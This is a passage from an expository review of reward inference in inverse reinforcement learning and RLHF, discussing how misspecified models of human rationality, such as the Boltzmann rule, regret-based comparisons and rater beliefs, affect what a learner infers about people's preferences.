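Skalse and Abate (2024) then studied how large the errors get in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. Their analysis suggests that "very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors" in the inferred reward. To see how, suppose Alice goes hungry instead of eating on one evening in 1,000. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, the learner infers that a meal is worth 6.9 more to her than no meal. If nearly all those hungry evenings were due to a habit of forgetting the time, and she would otherwise skip one meal in 100,000, the right figure is 11.5, so ignoring a habit that affects about one evening in 1,000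 makes the estimate 4.6 too low.

### A linear bound with a steep slope

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging theorem and one encouraging one. The discouraging theorem shows that when actions are continuous, for any data and any assumed model, there is a possible person who acts almost exactly as the model predicts, and for whom the recorded actions are the most likely ones, but whose true reward differs from the inferred reward by more than 70% of the largest possible distance.

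In an illustration by Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a single parameter sets whether they prefer high or low numbers. The learner sees one choice, 0.9, and infers that they prefer high numbers. But the person may prefer low numbers and have a bias that makes them a billion times too likely to pick a number in a tiny interval around 0.9. If the interval is narrow enough, they still almost never pick from it, so the learner's model of their choices is almost perfectly accurate. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, because the bias has to be exactly where the data fall.

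The encouraging theorem rules this person out and gives a bound:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · divergence

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how badly the assumed model, given the true reward, predicts the person's actions in the states they visit. The constant c is the smallest curvature of the log-probability of an action as the reward changes, and it must be positive for both the person and the model. Roughly, this means that someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla must never switch to vanilla because chocolate got better. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates this condition, but many natural biases satisfy it.

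In the earlier example, Alice gives in on 70% of evenings and goes to the café on the other 30%. At her true gap of 1, the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 predicts the café on 73% of evenings, so the divergence is 0.40. If the learner knows that the gap lies between −1 and 1, the rule's c is 0.197, which gives a bound of 4.1 on the squared error. The learner infers a gap of −0.85, which reverses her preference, but the squared error of (1 + 0.85)² = 3.4 is still within the bound.

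The bound is linear, but its slope can be very large. If the gap could be as large as 10, c would fall to 0.000045 and the factor 2/c would rise to about 44,000. This resolves much of the apparent conflict with Skalse and Abate. Small modelling errors do little damage when people waver between options but a lot when they are nearly certain, because a tiny change in probability then corresponds to a large change in reward.

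Hong and colleagues also bounded the divergence for particular biases. For a short-sighted person who discounts by γ* per step when the learner assumes γ, it is at most

2 · (number of actions) · (largest reward) · |γ − γ*| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ*))

With four actions, rewards up to 1, γ = 0.9 and γ* = 0.8, the formula gives 40. A model that guesses uniformly among four actions never has a divergence above ln 4 ≈ 1.39, so in a case like this we can learn from the formula which way the error grows, but little about its size.

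In experiments on three small grids, the learner had to infer the value of a distant goal from people who were short-sighted or who underestimated how often their moves would slip. In Lunar Lander, it had to infer where the landing pad was from pilots who misjudged the engine's power or were still learning to fly. In every case, the error in the inferred reward rose without sudden jumps as the learner's model diverged from how people actually behaved. The team also had ten people play the game and trained a network to imitate them. The players failed to allow for gravity and often crashed before they had flown far enough sideways. As the learner's model moved from a near-optimal pilot towards this imitation, its estimate of the pad's position improved steadily.

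In all these tests the unknown reward was a single number, and the theory assumes the data are enough to identify it. The results therefore apply only after someone has solved the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised. They still give a reason to keep improving models of people, since partly correcting a model also partly corrected the inferred reward.

### Mistakes that reveal preferences

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) had judged the Boltzmann rule more harshly a year earlier, in *Human irrationality*. They altered the equation that an optimal planner uses to update its values, one part at a time, to create eight kinds of imperfect planner, including noisy, optimistic, loss-averse and hyperbolic ones. In random worlds with 10 states, 2 actions and 64 possible reward functions, they could calculate exactly what a Bayesian learner should conclude from each planner's behaviour.

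When the learner wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10, its conclusions could be worse than its initial guess. For example, suppose Alice's gap is +1, but the learner starts with even odds between +1 and −1 and then observes her buying doughnuts on seven evenings out of ten. Each doughnut evening multiplies the odds of −1 by e^β, and each café evening divides them by the same factor. The four surplus doughnut evenings move the odds from even to about 55 to 1 in favor of the wrong answer if β = 1, and to e⁴⁰ to 1 if β = 10.

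Hong and colleagues reported a gentle decline, partly because they scored errors differently. They measured the distance between two numbers within a limited range, which caps the error. Chan and colleagues used log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true reward, which grows without limit as a learner becomes more confident in a wrong answer. In both papers, an approximate model of a bias helped. In many of Chan and colleagues' tests, a learner that knew the kind of bias but not its strength beat one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did a learner that confused one form of short-sightedness with another.

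More surprisingly, they found that a learner with the right model can learn more from a biased person than from a rational one. Every bias except loss aversion had some setting that improved inference in the random worlds. They repeated the test with a simulated driver who had to merge into traffic and might have any of four reward functions. The driver planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, and the learner knew how many.

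| Steps planned ahead | Log loss (lower is better) | Information gained | Return from a second method's inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.696 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.562 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.004 | 0.856 |

With four equally likely reward functions, a learner that has seen nothing has a log loss of ln 4 = 1.386. Watching the most far-sighted driver barely reduced this loss, because that driver merged in much the same way whatever they wanted. The short-sighted drivers swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed and merged otherwise. This difference splits the reward functions into two equally likely groups. Identifying the right group reduces the loss by ln 2 = 0.693, close to the reduction from watching the driver who looked three steps ahead.

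This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result that hyperbolic discounting can hide the reward, because a bias moves the point at which behaviour changes, and its effect depends on what the learner needs to know. Suppose the doughnuts are worth 4, walking is free, and Alice is at the corner. An optimal Alice goes to the café if it is worth more than 4, while a hyperbolic discounter with k = 2 goes only if it is worth more than 6.7. A learner who needs to know whether the café is worth 3 or 6 can therefore find out only from the optimal Alice, and one who needs to know whether it is worth 6 or 8 only from the discounter.

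Chan and colleagues used only simulated people, because a real person's reward function can't be observed and compared with the inferred one. They note that Shah and colleagues attributed the small benefit of learning a planner to a brittle neural network, and they present their own exact calculations as a measure of how much could be gained with better models.

### Clips that stop too early

While the objections so far concern how people act, a second line of criticism concerns the assumption that people comparing clips judge each one by the rewards it contains.

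Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 and two clips start four steps from a goal. In clip A, the agent walks three steps towards the goal and ends one step away. In clip B, it walks three steps in the opposite direction and ends seven steps away. Both clips have a return of −3, so the simple model predicts that people choose each half the time, but almost anyone would choose A. If the judge also counts the value of the end state, which is −1 for A and −7 for B, the totals are −4 and −10, and the logistic formula gives A a 99.8% chance.

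The regret model of Knox and colleagues makes the same prediction. For predictable actions,

regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards + V(end))

where V is the value of a state to someone who acts optimally from there on. Clip A has a regret of −4 − (−4) = 0 and clip B has a regret of 6.

Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons by regret always identify the best policies, whether or not the judge is noisy. Comparisons by summed reward fail to do so in several situations. For example, a learner can add a constant to every reward without changing any prediction about clips of equal length. This is harmless if every episode lasts equally long. But if the episode ends at the goal, the learner can't tell a reward of −1 per step from +1 per step, and an agent that earns +1 per step does best by never reaching the goal. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why researchers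 so often force their tasks to a fixed length.

To find out which model fits people better, they taught volunteers a delivery game on a 10-by-10 map, in which reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 choices from 50 people. The regret model described these choices better than summed rewards did, but neither described them well. The average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed rewards, against 0.69 for a coin toss, so the two models typically gave people's actual choices probabilities of about 57% and 54%.

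The effect on learning was clearer. With about 180 choices or more, both models led to near-optimal driving, but with 90 or fewer, the regret model succeeded more often. The summed model's results depended on a second batch of comparisons that Knox and colleagues had collected specifically to improve it. Without that batch, it produced a policy worse than random driving.

The criticism is weaker for chatbots. Knox and colleagues show that the two models coincide when actions have predictable results and both clips begin in the same state and run to the end of the task. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet these conditions if the conversation ends after the answer.

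### Values without a planner in the loop

Learning from regret requires V for every candidate reward function, which brings back the inner loop that comparisons had removed. Knox and colleagues avoided most of this work by planning in advance. They generated random reward functions, found a good policy for each and recorded its successor features, which measure how much of each rewarded thing the policy collects on average from each state.

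From Alice's corner, one stored policy might walk two blocks to a café meal, and another might walk one block to a doughnut. If each block subtracts 1 from the reward, the meal adds 6 and the doughnut adds 4, the policies score 4 and 3, so the value of the corner is about 4. If the next candidate reward lowers the meal to 4.5, the scores are 2.5 and 3, and the value is about 3. Scoring each new candidate takes only a few multiplications. The estimate is too low whenever the best policy for a candidate isn't among the stored ones, and the method as tested assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

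Another possibility is to let the raters do the planning. The regret model and the summed model both add up one number per step and put the difference between two totals through the logistic formula. In the regret model, that number is the action's advantage, which is its Q-value minus the value of the best action. At the corner, the advantage is 0 for the café turn and −1 for the doughnut turn. If people judge by regret but the learner uses the summed model, the "rewards" it learns are really advantages. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the consequences of this mistake.

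Learning an advantage by accident is convenient in the environment where people made the comparisons, because the best action always has an advantage of 0 and a policy can find it without looking ahead. But an advantage applies only to a particular turn on a particular map, so it becomes unreliable once the streets change, as the unsplit reward f did in adversarial IRL.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, let the learner infer V from the comparisons too. Their score for a clip is its bootstrapped return:

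sum of rewards + V(end)

Here V is the rater's estimate of what will follow, which may be wrong. The learner fits two unknown functions, r and V, to people's choices, using the usual Bradley–Terry loss and no planning step. In the example of the two clips, it would estimate the figures −1 and −7 from the data. The learner can separate r from V because V cancels when both clips end in the same place, so any preference between such clips must come from r.

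### What raters believe

This separation matters most when raters misunderstand the world. Suppose a treasure lies to the right, and a rater wrongly believes that a robot leaving the map on the left will reappear on the right. The rater will like clips that end at the left edge. A learner that uses the regret model with a correct map can fit these preferences only by assigning reward to the left edge itself. The bootstrapped model can represent the mistaken belief in V without changing the reward.

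Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works under two conditions. A reward function must be able to express what the person wants from whole futures, and the person must prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine after it. They then simulated two raters on a grid of 25 squares who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner. Only one believed that the map wrapped around. The learner recovered the same reward function from both raters.

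The method needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, for a problem with 50 unknown numbers. Christiano and colleagues reported three to five seconds per comparison, and at that rate a person would need between 12 and 21 hours. Learning was faster when both clips in a pair ended on the same square, because then V did not affect the choice. The method saves computation but takes more human time. It corrects only mistakes about what happens next, so if a rater liked long answers for no good reason, r would still reflect that preference.

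Raters also have beliefs about the system they are training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can reach its destination quickly along the edge of a cliff or slowly by a safe road. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver. If the trained car drives imperfectly, a rater who preferred that road has taught it to take a route where it could go off the cliff.

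Their model replaces the optimal policy in the regret formula with the policy that the rater expects the agent to follow. Two raters who want the same thing can therefore give different labels if they expect different behavior from the agent. Suppose a risky option earns 1 if the agent handles it well and −1 if it fails, and a safe option earns 0. A rater who expects the agent to succeed every time values the risky option at 1 and chooses it 73% of the time. A rater who knows that the agent will succeed only 40% of the time values it at −0.2 and chooses it 45% of the time.

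In a study with human raters, Dandekar and colleagues found that raters' beliefs about the agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences, and that simple interventions could change those beliefs. Simulations suggested that raters should usually judge by what the agent will be able to do after training, since labels that assumed a perfect agent often led to worse policies. The ideal label therefore depends on the training method and the amount of data, which makes it difficult to treat the labels as a record of what people want.

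### Letting β vary with the choice

In May 2026, Horter and colleagues tried to correct for cognitive biases in general without writing a model of any of them. They ask a language model to estimate D, the probability that a particular choice reflects a cognitive bias, and then set β for that choice alone:

β = logistic(k(θ − D))

θ is the threshold at which they begin to distrust a label, and k controls how abruptly β falls around it. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice with D = 0.8 gets β = 0.05 and a choice with D = 0.1 gets β = 0.98. The reward model then trains on the Bradley–Terry loss with these values of β, so suspect labels have about a twentieth of the usual influence.

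A β that depends on what Alice chose can recover her preference for the café, even though she gives in to doughnuts on seven evenings out of ten. No single positive β could do this. Suppose the judge gives her doughnut evenings D = 0.8 and her café evenings D = 0.1. The loss is then smallest when the café is worth about 2.8 more than the doughnuts. This has the right sign but overshoots the true gap of 1, because the formula is no longer a model of how people choose and the varying β acts as a set of weights on the data. At a gap of 1, the formula gives the café a probability of 0.73 and the doughnuts 0.49, which add up to more than 1.

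Weighting can make a choice count for less, but it can't reverse what the choice implies. If Alice bought doughnuts every evening, each label would count for little, but all of them would still favor doughnuts, and the learner would conclude that she prefers them. The method works only if some people resist the bias some of the time. D therefore has to describe the choice, not the question. When Horter and colleagues based β only on how much a question invites bias, accuracy fell to 9.4%, about the same as with no correction.

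They used two collections of questions designed to trigger biases such as anchoring and the sunk cost fallacy. BRU has 205 multiple-choice questions on 8 biases, written with a psychologist's help. CogBias has about 29,000 usable cases on 29 biases. They paired the correct answer to each question with one that a biased person would give. The preference labels were simulated, with no human raters, and by default three labels favoured the biased answer for every one that favoured the correct answer.

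They used these labels to train a reward model based on Mistral-7B, a small open language model, and then trained a policy on the learned reward. The table shows the share of correct answers on CogBias. Mistral-7B scored 42.4% before any of this training.

| Biased labels per correct label | Fixed β = 1 | Variable β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a fixed β and three biased labels for every unbiased one imply that the biased answer is better, so the policy learns to give it almost every time. Other fixed values of β and random ones did no better. On BRU, the variable β reached 49.2%, against 9 to 10% for the alternatives. That was 8.3 points above the untrained model, but the test set had only 21 questions and the 8.3-point difference wasn't statistically significant. Performance on TruthfulQA, a test of common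 misconceptions, hardly changed.

Horter and colleagues set k = 30 and θ = 0.4 for CogBias, so β drops from 0.95 at D = 0.3 to 0.05 at D = 0.5. This comes close to deleting the labels that the judge suspects. They did not report a comparison with deleting those labels, so it is hard to say how much the formula contributes beyond what a good filter would.

The knowledge about bias comes from the judge. For BRU, the judge was ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, which identified the more biased answer 98.0% of the time. For CogBias, it was a version of Mistral-7B, which managed 82.2% after 20 annotated examples of each bias were used to find the types on which it consistently picked the less biased answer, and its scores on those types were reversed. Compared with a fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, but by a point at most where it was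 close to guessing.

In 2016, a modeller who wanted a learner to allow for temptation had to write a planner that gives in to it and run that planner for every candidate reward. Here a language model detects the mistake using what it learned from human writing, so nobody has to simulate how the mistake comes about. This takes one model judgement per label. The method still relies on the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann said a learner needs, which is now contained in what the judge counts as a bias and in the annotated examples. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism when a language model overrules what people say they prefer. They defend overruling people for biases that psychologists have long studied, where experiments show that people choose less rationally. This is easier to accept for a question about probability, which has a right answer,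 than for Alice's dinner.

### The case for the Boltzmann rule

Several independent arguments lead to the exponential formula known as the Boltzmann rule. In 1977 the psychologist John Yellott analyzed a model in which people add an independent random error to the value of each option and pick the highest total. If their choices among three or more options satisfy a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives, the errors must have one particular distribution, which produces the Boltzmann rule. In 2015 two economists, Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay, derived a form of the rule for people who must put effort into learning about their options. Both accounts describe people who are limited but unbiased, so they support the rule as a model of random error but not of temptation.

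In July 2026, *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* derived the Boltzmann model for agents that act over time. The main step of the proof assumes that the better of two options is always more likely to be chosen, and that the odds between them depend only on the difference in their values. Suppose A is 1 better than B, and B is 1 better than C. If a difference of 1 gives odds of 3 to 1, the odds of A over C must be 3 × 3 = 9 to 1. Because the odds multiply when the differences add, they must be exponential in the difference. A further axiom, which ties an option's probability to the value lost by removing it, yields the term that rewards randomness in the reinforcement learning methods behind guided cost learning and its successors.

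The argument needs at least three options. With two, there is no chain of odds to multiply and any rising curve satisfies the axioms, so the proof doesn't single out the logistic formula for the pairwise comparisons that RLHF depends on. The paper also offers its axioms as advice on how an artificial agent should choose, whereas the psychologist Duncan Luce used a similar axiom in 1959 to model people. An engineer could therefore accept the axioms and the proof and still doubt that raters are Boltzmann-rational.

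The contested axiom is independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the odds between two options to stay the same whatever else is available. Suppose Alice goes to the café 73% of the time, and an identical second doughnut shop opens next to the first. Under the axiom, she will now go to the café only 58% of the time, because each doughnut shop draws its own share of visits. But if she sees the shops as interchangeable, she will keep going to the café 73% of the time. A learner that assumes the axiom will then infer that the café is worth 1.69 more to her than doughnuts, instead of 1.

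Language models often produce near-duplicates. The paper describes a case with ten paraphrases of one answer and a single different answer, all equally good. The Boltzmann rule gives the paraphrases a combined 91% of the probability. The paper also cites a 2023 study by Xu and others, which found that reward models trained under the Bradley–Terry assumption misrank answers when one type has many near-duplicates among the candidates.

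Economists handle this problem by grouping similar options and modeling the choice of a group first, then the choice of an option within it, so the axiom has to hold only inside each group. According to *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, nobody seems to have developed a version of RLHF that does this. The paper also proposes a simple test of whether the axiom suits a problem, which is to fix two options, add others and see whether the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other change. A dataset of isolated pairs can't be used for this test, because no rater sees a third option.
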